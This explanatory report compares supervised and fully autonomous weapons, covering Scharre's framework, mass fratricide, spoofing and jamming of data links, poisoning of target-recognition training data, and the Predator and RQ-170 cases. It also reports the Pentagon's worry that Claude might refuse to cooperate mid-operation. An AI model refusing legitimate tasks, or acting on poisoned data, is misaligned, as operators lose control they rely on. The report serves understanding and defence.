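# Human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons: how supervision affects security and reliability

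## What a supervised weapon is, and how weapons fail or are compromised

A human-supervised weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon also selects and attacks targets by itself, but nobody can intervene in time. The far more common semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved.

Since about 1980 the US Navy has had supervised guns that can shoot at incoming missiles without an order for each shot. Military planners now want to use such weapons much more widely. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine. Its drafters envision a move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", Bloomberg reported in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV. They also leave room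 for fully autonomous systems, which they say the speed of future wars may require.

Whether human supervision makes a weapon safer depends partly on which risk is being considered. An operator may be able to stop the weapon when it goes wrong, but doing so from a distance requires a communication link to the weapon, which an enemy may also be able to exploit.

### What the person can do, and when

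These weapons are usually classified by what a person can still do once the machine is running. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) distinguishes three arrangements. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine does a task, then waits for a person's approval before continuing. In supervised operation, it continues unless the person halts it. In fully autonomous operation, the person cannot watch the machine and correct it in time. People in the field often call these having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, where the loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting.

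An anti-radiation missile, such as the American HARM, homes in on the signals of an enemy radar. In its simplest use, a pilot detects a particular radar, decides to attack it and fires. The pilot cannot call the missile back, but the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target and the missile only has to reach it. "Human in the loop" therefore means that a person picks the target, whether or not anyone can call off the attack after launch.

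The Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy mounts on its ships as a last defence against missiles, is a supervised weapon when it runs in automatic mode. Its radar searches the sky, its computer classifies objects as threats by their speed and course, and the gun opens fire. A sailor at a console can order it to hold fire, but has little time to do so. The gun fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, and at that rate one continuous burst would empty its magazine of about 1,550 rounds in about 20 seconds.

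The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a small aircraft that circles over an area and then crashes into its target), is the standard example of full autonomy. A crew launches it towards a region where they expect enemy radars. It can search there for hours, and when it picks up a radar signal of the right type, it dives on the source. The crew chooses the region and the kind of target, but not the specific radar, which they may not know exists.

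HARM and Harpy both home in on radar signals, but only HARM is used against a specific radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy also flies for hours, during which it can encounter something its crew did not foresee.

Scharre puts most weight on time to correction, the time between when a system starts to behave wrongly and when a person can correct it. A semi-autonomous weapon that makes a mistake has to wait for approval before it acts again. With a supervised weapon, correction is delayed while messages travel and the operator recognizes the problem and works out what to do. With a fully autonomous weapon, the delay lasts until the task ends. Scharre compares this to a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner finds out how it behaved on coming home.

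The three labels describe how a weapon is being used at a given moment, so the label that fits a weapon can change. Many weapons, including the Patriot air-defence system, have several modes, and a crew can switch between them in the middle of a battle. A supervised drone that loses its radio link has no supervisor until the link returns. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States, instead bases its approval rule on the modes a weapon has, so a system with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes falls under the same rule as other autonomous weapons.

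The degree of supervision is also separate from the weapon's complexity. A land mine is a very simple weapon that nobody supervises, while a modern air-defence network runs on an enormous amount of software and has a crew watching throughout. Scharre treats complexity separately because it affects a different part of control, which is whether the operators can predict what the machine will do. He thinks the risks of a very simple autonomous weapon may be manageable if people use it only in narrow, well-understood settings. As the software grows, operators find it harder to know its limits, and they may learn of a limit only when the weapon crosses it. A supervisor may be able to step in when a prediction turns out wrong, but does not make the software easier to predict.

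### Reliability and security

A weapon is reliable if it does what its operators intended when no enemy interferes, and secure if it still does so when an enemy interferes. A failure is a lapse in reliability. A compromise is a lapse in security, in which an enemy gains control of the weapon or corrupts its software, data or sensor inputs. Either may lead to an unintended engagement, an attack on something the operators did not mean to attack.

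A weapon can be secure or reliable without being both. A drone that has never missed in testing is reliable, but it is insecure if it obeys any radio message in the right format. An enemy would struggle to compromise a sealed munition with no radio receiver, but if its target-recognition program is poor, it will still hit the wrong truck.

Reliability and security also call for different evidence. Engineers can estimate how often ordinary faults occur by running the weapon many times under realistic conditions. But an enemy chooses the conditions, looking for an input that makes the weapon fail and saving it for when the failure will do the most harm. A long clean test record is therefore good evidence of reliability but weak evidence of security, unless the testers also attacked the weapon as a skilled enemy would.

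Official usage does not always distinguish failure from compromise. When the Pentagon issued the first version of its directive in 2012, the Federation of American Scientists quoted its list of the causes of "failures", which included enemy cyber attacks along with human error, malfunctions and coding mistakes. Scharre likewise counts hacking as one way an autonomous system can fail, because he treats any loss of effective control as a failure. In the 2023 text, by contrast, the Department of Defense tells designers to consider both unintended engagements and interference by "unauthorized parties".

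The broad usage has some merit because a weapon that has turned on a friendly convoy looks much the same to the operator whatever the cause, and the first response is always to stop it. But the cause affects whether that will work. A software bug does not react to the operator, whereas an enemy who has got into the weapon might have disabled the stop command beforehand.

The cause may also be hard to establish afterwards, since an attacker may want the failure to look like an accident. In a June 2026 letter on the planned revision of the directive, US senator Gallego (2026) warned that an incident could lead to American forces losing access to foreign bases and airspace. He argued that this raises the risk that a foreign adversary will deliberately trigger one by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

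### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a supervised drone is searching an area of countryside for enemy missile launchers. The operator sits many kilometres away at a control station, the set of screens, computers and radios from which a crew monitors and commands a weapon. A data link carries the drone's reports to the operator and the operator's commands back. The drone may attack any launcher it finds there unless the operator stops it. Real weapons that find their own targets go through roughly these steps.

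**Sensor.** The drone's camera records what is below, and its satellite-navigation receiver determines where the drone is. Both can fail without enemy action. For example, low sun or dust can blur the picture so that a vehicle appears as a dark smear. An enemy can also compromise the receiver by spoofing, which means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. The drone could then search the wrong valley while its instruments show it in the right one.

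The **classifier** is software that compares the picture with patterns it has learned and attaches a label, such as "missile launcher", usually with a score for how well the picture fits. If the developers trained it only on pictures taken in summer, it may fail in snow and label a crane lorry as a launcher. An enemy who gained access to the training pictures could also plant examples that teach the software to overlook launchers with a certain marking. The enemy could do this months before take-off and would not need to send anything to the drone in flight.

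**Decision.** Another program checks the conditions for an attack: the labelled object must have a high enough score and be inside the permitted area, with no friendly unit nearby. This step fails if someone entered the boundary incorrectly, or if the list of friendly positions is an hour old. An intruder in the control station's computers can compromise it by altering the list, so that the drone applies its rules correctly but to false data.

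**Firing.** The drone releases its weapon or dives. A guidance fin may jam and send either one into the house next to the target. An enemy with access to the supply chain may have tampered with a component so that the warhead does not go off. At some point in this step the attack becomes irreversible, so a later stop command has no effect.

**Report to the operator.** Throughout the flight, the drone sends back pictures and status messages, which the operator watches for signs of trouble. The link can lag, so the operator may be watching a scene that is ten seconds old. An enemy can also jam the link by drowning out its signal, leaving the operator unable to monitor the drone or reach it. Spoofing is also possible here, and it is worse than jamming because the operator sees a forged picture instead of a blank screen that would reveal a problem, and so has no reason to intervene.

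A system's attack surface is all the points at which an enemy can try to influence it. For this drone, it includes the lens, the navigation receiver, the training pictures, the parts suppliers, the control station, the radio link and the operator, whom an enemy can also deceive.

The ways a weapon can fail or be compromised depend on how it is controlled. After deciding on a target, a semi-autonomous version waits for the operator's approval before firing. A fully autonomous version has no live view or stop command for the operator, so an attacker can't target either one. It can still fail in every other way, and attackers can still compromise it through its sensors, software, mission data or parts. Much of the disagreement about supervised weapons is over whether closing off those two points of attack is worth losing the operator's ability to watch and stop the weapon.

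### Disputed terms

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the official American definitions, which differ from those above. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Supervised weapons are a subclass whose operators can intervene to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Under these definitions, a Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even when a sailor is ready to switch it off, so a general claim about "autonomous weapons" may cover both the Phalanx and the Harpy.

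American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Michael Horowitz, who was the Pentagon official responsible for the policy's 2023 update, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders keep citing this nonexistent requirement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before that update, points out that the phrase never appears in the policy. The belief has persisted. When Bloomberg asked about the new targeting doctrine in June 2026, a Pentagon official replied that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

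Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop the word "loop" altogether. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on where one draws it. His example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, steering and deciding when to switch the system on. If it is only the control of speed and distance, the same driver is on the loop, monitoring. DiNapoli sees the same problem with the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly beside its fighters. The pilot of the crewed aircraft "calls plays" and the uncrewed aircraft carry them out. Some would put that pilot on the loop, but DiNapoli notes that a former NATO secretary general regards a person who only gives the initial order as out of it.

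DiNapoli's more serious objection is that the loop terms set no minimum for how much a person must contribute. Someone who studies each target for ten minutes and someone who clicks "approve" every few seconds both count as being in the loop.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Under that definition, software that doesn't directly fire a weapon could still be part of an autonomous weapon. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) considers the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap.

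The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and nongovernmental organisations want regulation or a ban. The definition used would determine whether a ban covered every ship's defensive gun or only weapons like the Harpy. The American definitions may also change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year.

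A weapon's security and reliability depend less on whether it is called supervised or fully autonomous than on what the operator can see, how quickly the operator can stop it, and what an enemy can reach.

### Three positions

One position is that supervision limits damage, because a person who can stop a weapon can end a failure or compromise that would otherwise continue until the weapon completed its task or ran out of ammunition.

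Supervision also creates openings for attack, because an enemy can jam, spoof or take over the data link and control station that let an operator watch and stop a weapon.

Finally, supervisors rarely have real control, because a person watching a fast machine usually has too little time and information, and trusts the machine too much, to stop it when it matters.

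## The case that supervision limits the damage

In a report published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre describes a human operator who supervises a weapon and can halt it as a fail-safe. The operator may be able to keep the weapon from repeating a mistake. Scharre does not claim that supervision prevents failures, since the operator may find out that the weapon is going wrong only after it has hit something.

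### Damage potential

The risk of using a weapon depends on how likely it is to fail and how much harm a failure would do. Scharre's case for supervision is mostly about the harm, which he measures by damage potential, the damage a malfunctioning weapon could do before a person corrects it.

Damage potential depends partly on what he calls inherent hazard, meaning how much harm the machine can do if it performs its task badly. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one that fires a taser, and one that targets people is more dangerous to civilians than one that targets only tanks or radars. Damage potential also depends on the surroundings. A self-driving car can do much more harm on a crowded street than on a closed track.

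Damage potential also depends on how long it takes to correct a failure, how fast the weapon attacks one target after another, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs could do far more damage than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

Supervision directly changes only one of these factors, the time to correction, so its value depends on the others. For example, stopping a weapon an hour sooner does not reduce the damage if it has already fired its only missile.

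Scharre also adds up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type in use at the time, because a software flaw in one is probably present in all of them. A small munition that seems tolerable by itself may therefore seem too dangerous when an army has a thousand in the air.

### Four weapons that hunt radars

To show how control affects the outcome, Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. He supposes that all four have the same seeker (the sensor that finds the target) and the same targeting software, and that the software mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. Two of them, HARM and Harpy, are real munitions that can each strike only once. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base.

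| Weapon | Control | Time in the air | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | Semi-autonomous | About 4.5 minutes | One warhead, small search area |
| Harpy | Fully autonomous | Over 2.5 hours | One warhead |
| Radar-hunting drone | Semi-autonomous | Hours | A person approves each target |
| Radar-hunting drone | Fully autonomous | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | Its supply of missiles |

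A HARM can hit a misidentified object only if the object is within the seeker's narrow view during the missile's short flight. If it hits one, the pilot can choose not to fire another. A Harpy, like a HARM, can hit only one wrong target, but it searches longer and over a wider area, so it is more likely to find one. Its crew can stop launching more, but may be unable to recall those already in the air.

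A semi-autonomous drone, like a fully autonomous one, can search for radars for hours. When it finds a radar, it sends the details to a controller, perhaps with a picture, and waits for approval to attack. If one of its missiles goes astray, the controller can refuse to approve another attack. The fully autonomous drone could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, possibly over thousands of miles. Even if it attacked nothing, a drone that had stopped responding to commands would disrupt friendly operations, much as a minefield laid by accident would.

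This is a thought experiment, and none of the four weapons is supervised. A supervised drone would presumably fall between the two hypothetical ones. Its first wrong attack would probably go ahead because it would not wait for approval, but a controller who saw the result could call off the next if the drone took several minutes to fly between radars. Scharre still regards supervised weapons as riskier than semi-autonomous ones, and accepts that several unintended engagements could happen before an operator steps in.

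Counting wrong attacks can also understate the harm. Scharre worries that a state might send fully autonomous drones to patrol during a crisis, and that one might attack a legitimate military target that nobody had decided to attack. If that attack starts a war, a supervisor who stops the drone from attacking again prevents little of the damage. A semi-autonomous drone would be much safer because a human would have to approve the attack first.

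### A worked example

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a launcher carries 16 missiles, and a software fault makes it fire one at a wrong target every 10 seconds, starting at zero. If an operator stops it after 25 seconds, it has fired three missiles, at 0, 10 and 20 seconds, and has 13 left. Without a supervisor, it fires all 16 at wrong targets, the last at 150 seconds.

Ten launchers with the same flaw would fire 30 missiles if operators stopped each of them after 25 seconds, and 160 if nobody did. The total stays at 30 only if every launcher has its own alert operator or one command stops them all. If a single operator stops the first launcher after 25 seconds and then needs another 10 seconds for each of the others, the second launcher fires four missiles, the third fires five and the tenth fires 12, for a total of 75. Supervision still prevents more than half of the wrong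 shots, but the wait for a single operator adds 45 missiles.

The rate of fire matters even more. If the faulty launcher fired a missile every second, it would be empty after 15 seconds, and a stop command at 25 seconds would come too late to prevent any launches. The Phalanx gun can empty its magazine almost as quickly, though a sailor can still stop it between engagements.

Scharre counts at least 30 countries with supervised defensive weapons, which they acquired because a mass of incoming rockets or missiles could overwhelm human operators. Militaries therefore have the most experience supervising weapons that act too fast for a supervisor to prevent much damage, which complicates the case for supervision. A supervisor would prevent more damage with a slow weapon that carries plenty of ammunition, such as a drone on a long patrol.

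Financial markets have had a similar problem with speed. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10 percent within minutes, and automated trading programs at least made the crash worse. People were in principle supervising the market, but the programs traded too fast for them to respond. Regulators have since pursued circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices fall too quickly. Scharre points out that no outside authority can halt a war in the same way.

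The launcher example also gives a rough idea of how much risk a data link could add before it outweighed the benefit of supervision. In each incident, the launcher fires three missiles at wrong targets with a supervisor and 16 without. If the stop command always works, the supervised launcher would need to have incidents more than five times as often to fire more missiles at wrong targets overall. This calculation would not hold if an enemy could both cause an incident and block the command.

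Scharre thinks that fully autonomous weapons "would be a strange choice" for anyone worried about hacking. Cutting the communications link makes a break-in less likely, but malicious software can still get in during maintenance, for instance on a USB drive, and nobody could then retake control of the weapon in flight. He judges the ability to intervene to be worth more than the lower chance of a break-in, but does not estimate either.

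### One flaw in many weapons

Fratricide is the military term for an attack on one's own side. Soldiers sometimes do this by mistake, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people across a battlefield would make the same error in the same way. Identical software, however, can repeat an error wherever the same conditions arise. He calls the result mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack friendly forces.

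Suppose that each of ten gunners has a 1 in 100 chance of mistaking a new friendly vehicle for an enemy one. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten make the mistake is one in a hundred billion billion. Now suppose that ten guns run the same program, which has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a flaw that always causes this mistake. The chance that all ten guns make it is then 1 in 100. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but with the shared program either all ten guns make the mistake or none do.

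Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one flaw or attack defeats several units or safeguards together. Weapons in different places that run identical software will all fail at the same moment only if they all meet the conditions that trigger the flaw. But an enemy who discovers the flaw can try to create those conditions everywhere at once.

Testing reduces the danger, but a good test result can be misleading when many weapons are in use. Scharre gives the example of a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly unit it encounters. Over a million encounters, such weapons would attack friendly forces about 100 times, even though a policymaker might consider that error rate safe.

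A human operator adds a second safeguard that may still work when the software fails. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases, uses both. Its software marks a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft, and Scharre says it tracks those aircraft more precisely than a person could. Before authorizing the gun to fire, an operator checks that the target really is a rocket or mortar shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The operator may notice an aircraft that the software has mistracked, and the no-fire zones still apply if a tired operator misses one. C-RAM is semi-autonomous, however, so it cannot fire until the operator approves. A supervised weapon does not wait for approval, so its operator may have to catch a mistake while it is already firing.

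A second source of information can help a human supervisor catch a targeting error, as a case from the Kosovo war shows. On 17 April 1999 an American F-15E crew launched a remotely guided weapon at coordinates where they expected a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's camera became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer decided to steer the weapon into an empty field. The coordinates had been wrong. When the crew later reviewed the tape, they could identify a church but no radar.

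People can also fail together when their information is wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) describes an error he made while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

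Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, mainly because he thinks machines lack the necessary judgment. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. He also thinks an AI system that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. His experience supports having people and software check each other, but it also shows the limits of a human check, since he had several sources and still got it wrong. A supervisor who sees only the target label produced by the weapon's own software has even less chance of catching an error.

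### The false alarm of 1983

Supporters of human control often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty when a new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles at the Soviet Union. His orders were to report an attack to his superiors. But he expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he had doubts about the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. In Scharre's account, he reported a malfunction instead. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm.

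Petrov's decision shows that a person can catch an error that a system's designers failed to anticipate. He relied on his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably start, which the satellite data did not include. Scharre notes that an automatic system in his place would have followed its programming. Its programmers could have included a rule to doubt small attacks, but only if they had thought of it beforehand.

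The incident is much weaker evidence about supervised weapons, because Petrov was judging a warning system that could not launch anything. His superiors would still have had to decide how to respond, and nobody knows what they would have done. If Petrov did nothing, he would not pass the warning on, whereas a supervised weapon keeps attacking unless its operator stops it. That makes his role closer to that of a person in the loop, and he had minutes to think.

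A single incident also can't show how often people judge warnings correctly. Petrov is famous because he doubted a false alarm, but an officer with the same doubts might dismiss a real attack. No enemy was trying to deceive him, either. The sunlight happened to trigger a warning of an implausibly small attack, while someone forging a warning would have reason to make it convincing.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

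In early 2026, the reliability of AI in fully autonomous weapons became part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. The military was already using Claude for tasks like intelligence analysis and operational planning. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, but Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

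Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons might "prove critical for our national defense". But he considered today's most advanced AI systems "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and said that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. According to Amodei, Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

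The Pentagon's first answers were mostly about who should decide. Its chief spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons without human involvement (The Hacker News, *Pentagon Designates Anthropic*, 2026). But he insisted on access for all lawful purposes and said no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that a company should not add restrictions beyond those Congress has passed (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Amodei replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions (O'Brien and Toropin, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, 2026).

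Michael later gave a fuller answer on a podcast, which SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* covered. He said the military was developing procedures to match the degree of autonomy to the risk. In his main example, the United States has only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, while an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would take place in space. He also asked who could object to a laser that protects a base full of sleeping soldiers by shooting down drones on its own.

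Michael said Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile defence case and for a drone swarm, but he thought exceptions could not work because he couldn't predict every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputed parts of his account of the talks.

Michael's examples fit Scharre's framework well. A defensive weapon firing at a missile in space has few wrong things to hit, so its inherent hazard is low. His examples also illustrate the harm done when a weapon fails to fire, which damage potential leaves out. An operator who mistakenly stops a missile defence system may cause more deaths than the system would have caused. But these examples do not show that a model like Claude would be reliable in a fully autonomous weapon on a crowded battlefield. Amodei gave no error rates, so his statement is an informed judgment from the manufacturer, not a measurement.

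Their positions on supervised weapons are less clear. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", so the exclusion doesn't seem to cover supervised weapons. Parnell's "human involvement" could mean anything from approving every target to switching the weapon on.

On 5 March the Pentagon announced that it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in military contracts. In court, the Pentagon raised a concern about reliability, that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. A federal appeals court in Washington found that concern reasonable on 25 September and upheld the designation, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. A California court had ruled for Anthropic in August under a different law.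 The Pentagon has since stopped using the company's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic has challenged the Washington ruling.

Anthropic feared that a model would attack something it shouldn't, while the Pentagon feared that it would refuse a legitimate task. A supervisor with a stop button can help stop a wrong attack, but needs another way to act if the model refuses.

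### Noticing the problem and stopping the weapon

Supervision can limit damage only if the operator notices that the weapon is behaving wrongly. Scharre compares two drivers of self-driving cars. An attentive driver in a slow car can make it safer by taking the wheel, but a driver who isn't paying attention at highway speed in dense traffic has only "the illusion of control". Experiments are needed to show how often weapon operators notice trouble. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft even with people in charge.

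The stop command also has to reach the weapon and work before the damage is done. When Scharre wrote, supervised weapons were on ships, bases and vehicles with people aboard or nearby. The crew had controls wired to the weapon and could physically disable it if the software did not respond. An operator supervising a drone from a distance cannot physically disable it and depends on a data link, which may fail.

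Scharre also warns that a single attack could make weapons fire at the wrong targets and prevent operators from retaking control. If that happened to the ten launchers in the example, they would fire all 160 missiles even with an alert operator watching each launcher.

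## The case that supervision gives attackers a way in

Supervising a weapon from a distance requires a data link, a control station, a display that shows what the weapon is doing and a command that the weapon will obey. An enemy can try to intercept, falsify or take over each of these. Because the weapon has to accept orders from outside, anyone who can pass for the operator can give it orders too.

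The danger is greatest if an enemy takes over the control station, because the intruder then controls the weapon and the supervisor can no longer stop it. If one station supervises fifty weapons, a single break-in may reach all fifty. A fully autonomous weapon with no radio receiver has no control link for an enemy to take over in flight.

In *Why America Wants Drones That Can Kill Without Humans*, the writer Joshua Foust (2013) discussed lethal autonomous robots as a possible answer to the American wish for more secure drones. According to Business Insider's summary of his argument, such robots are more secure than piloted drones because they have no satellite link to an operator, and so no "network soft spot" for a terrorist to seize. *With Drone Warfare, America Approaches The Robo-Rubicon*, on the website of the Washington defence think tank CSBA, predicts that operators will struggle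 to communicate with distant weapons in a war against a country like China, and concludes that unmanned weapons "will be impossible to protect unless they are made autonomous". An essay in Small Wars Journal also predicts that autonomy will protect combat robots from hijackers.

Foust compares autonomous weapons with remotely piloted drones, whose pilots send a constant stream of orders. A supervised weapon needs fewer orders, but it still has to send reports and listen for a stop command, so the argument also applies to it.

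### Reports from the weapon

An enemy who can read a weapon's reports learns where it is and what its camera is pointing at. People on the ground can then hide, move their equipment or keep still until the weapon leaves. Encryption protects against this by scrambling messages so that only someone with the right key can read them.

American Predator drones, which were remotely piloted and could carry missiles, sent their video to the ground unencrypted. In December 2009 a US defence official confirmed that Iraqi militants had been intercepting the live video, according to AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009). The militants used programs such as SkyGrabber, which cost $25.95 and was designed to pick up music, films and other files that people download from the internet. American troops first discovered the interception in late 2008, when they captured a militant whose laptop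 contained drone video, and they found much more of this video in July 2009, according to a *Wall Street Journal* passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Insurgents Have Not Hacked U.S. Drones* (2009).

Officials had no evidence that the militants could control the drones or interfere with their flights. The Predator case therefore shows only that insurgents with cheap software could watch what an American drone crew was watching.

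The US government had known about the weakness since the 1990s but assumed its enemies could not exploit it. Fixing it would have delayed the programme and raised the drone's price, according to the *Wall Street Journal* (quoted in Willison, 2009), and some officials feared that encryption would slow the sharing of urgent information with allies.

Bellovin (2009), a computer scientist, suggests some technical reasons for the Predator's unencrypted video in *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos*. Video encryption equipment was uncommon when engineers designed the drone in the mid-1990s, and it might have added considerable cost and weight. By the time interception became easy, the military owned many ground stations built to receive the unprotected signal. Bellovin also doubts that sending a weak signal directly to the ground offers much protection. Over flat terrain, a drone at 1,500 metres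 has a line of sight to everything within almost 140 kilometres, and a good antenna can make up for low power.

Encryption also requires key management, which means giving the right keys to the right people and keeping them from everyone else. A drone may broadcast its video to many units. If they all share one key, an enemy who captures a single ground station can decrypt everything, but schemes that avoid this are more complicated for soldiers in the field. Bellovin compares the lives that might be lost because video is intercepted with those that might be lost because of mistakes with keys. The trade-off is harsher for a supervised weapon, because if it accepts only commands sent with the right key and a crew loads the wrong one, it will reject a genuine order to stop.

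Cheap drones have brought back the old problem of intercepted video. In June 2026 a Russian serviceman described a handheld receiver that displays video from Ukrainian FPV drones, which pilots fly by watching the picture from an onboard camera. Sputnik's *New Handheld Device Lets Russian Troops Hack Ukrainian FPV Drone Feeds* (2026) quotes him as saying that it works from about two kilometres away on average, and that soldiers use it to see whether a drone is coming towards them. Sputnik is Russian state media, and the serviceman is its only source for the claim. Despite the word "Hack" in the headline, he describes only watching the video, which would give soldiers time to take cover but not let them control the drone.

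An enemy who can also falsify reports can keep the operator from noticing that anything is wrong. To prevent this, the weapon can authenticate its reports by using a secret key to calculate a short code from each message and sending the code with it. The control station, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects any message whose code does not match. A matching code shows that the message came from someone with the key and that nobody altered it on the way. The message can still be wrong, because if a faulty classifier mistakes a crane lorry for a launcher, the weapon will send that mistake with a valid code.

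### Commands to the weapon

An enemy who can send commands gains whatever powers the operator has. For a supervised weapon, these might include changing the search area, updating the list of friendly positions and calling off an attack. A forged update to the list could make the weapon attack the operator's own side. Authentication is again the main protection, and it works well if engineers build it properly.

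Suppose every command carries a 128-bit code. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible codes, and only one is right for a given command. An attacker without the key who sent a million guesses a second for a year would make about 3 × 10^13 guesses, and the chance that any of them succeeded would be about one in ten trillion trillion.

The attacker could instead record a genuine command and resend it later, but the weapon can reject repeats if the operator's equipment numbers each command. A sensible attacker would therefore stop guessing and try to find a mistake in the software, steal the key or break into the control station.

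Some drones in the war in Ukraine seem to lack this protection, if their attackers' claims are true. In Rambler's *Российские хакеры научились взламывать дроны ВСУ* ("Russian hackers have learned to break into Ukrainian army drones"), a hacker who calls himself PalachPro says that his side forces Ukrainian tactical copters to land in large numbers, intercepts video from FPV drones, and can plant malicious code in captured ground stations. The report rests on his word, and he has an obvious reason to exaggerate. But he admits that it is still extremely difficult to reprogram a long-range attack drone in flight, and long-range drones most resemble the supervised drone in the earlier example.

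### Iran and the RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone that had come down in the country almost intact. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Exclusive: Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an anonymous Iranian engineer working on the captured drone says that Iranian specialists first cut its communications, which put it on autopilot. He says they then sent it false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran while its instruments showed it at its home base in Afghanistan.

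American officials blamed a malfunction, and a senior official told Fox News that the Iranian claim was "ludicrous". US specialists also doubted it, for reasons given in the Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* Iran would first have had to find the drone, and Dennis Gormley, an expert on unmanned aircraft at the University of Pittsburgh, did not think its air defences could detect one so hard to see on radar. Iran would then have had to jam an encrypted GPS signal for a long time at high altitude. The hardest step would have been replacing that signal with a false one that the drone's software would accept. James Lewis of CSIS thought Iran might have managed it with Russian or Chinese help. Most of the experts thought the drone had more likely failed and glided to a rough landing.

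The aircraft's condition does not settle whether it landed or crashed. Iran argued that a crash would have done more damage, but when it showed the drone on television, banners covered the underside. The engineer said the belly was damaged because the landing site's altitude differed from the home base's by a few metres. The American experts took the hidden landing gear as a sign of a crash. However, Robert Densmore, a former US Navy specialist in electronic warfare, considered it "certainly possible" to send a drone off course by manipulating its GPS.

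If the engineer's account is true, the incident gives only limited support to the argument against supervision. He says his colleagues landed the drone "without having to crack the remote-control signals and communications". They first cut it off from its crew and then deceived its navigation receiver, which a fully autonomous aircraft would probably need as well. If the RQ-170 had had no link, they could have skipped the first step. But a working link could have helped, since a crew in contact with the drone might have noticed that it was descending in the wrong country.

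### The control station and its maintenance network

An intruder in the control station does not have to break the data link's encryption, because the station's own equipment decrypts the reports and adds the right codes to the commands. The usual protection is to keep the station's computers off public networks and to separate those that control the weapon from those that do other work.

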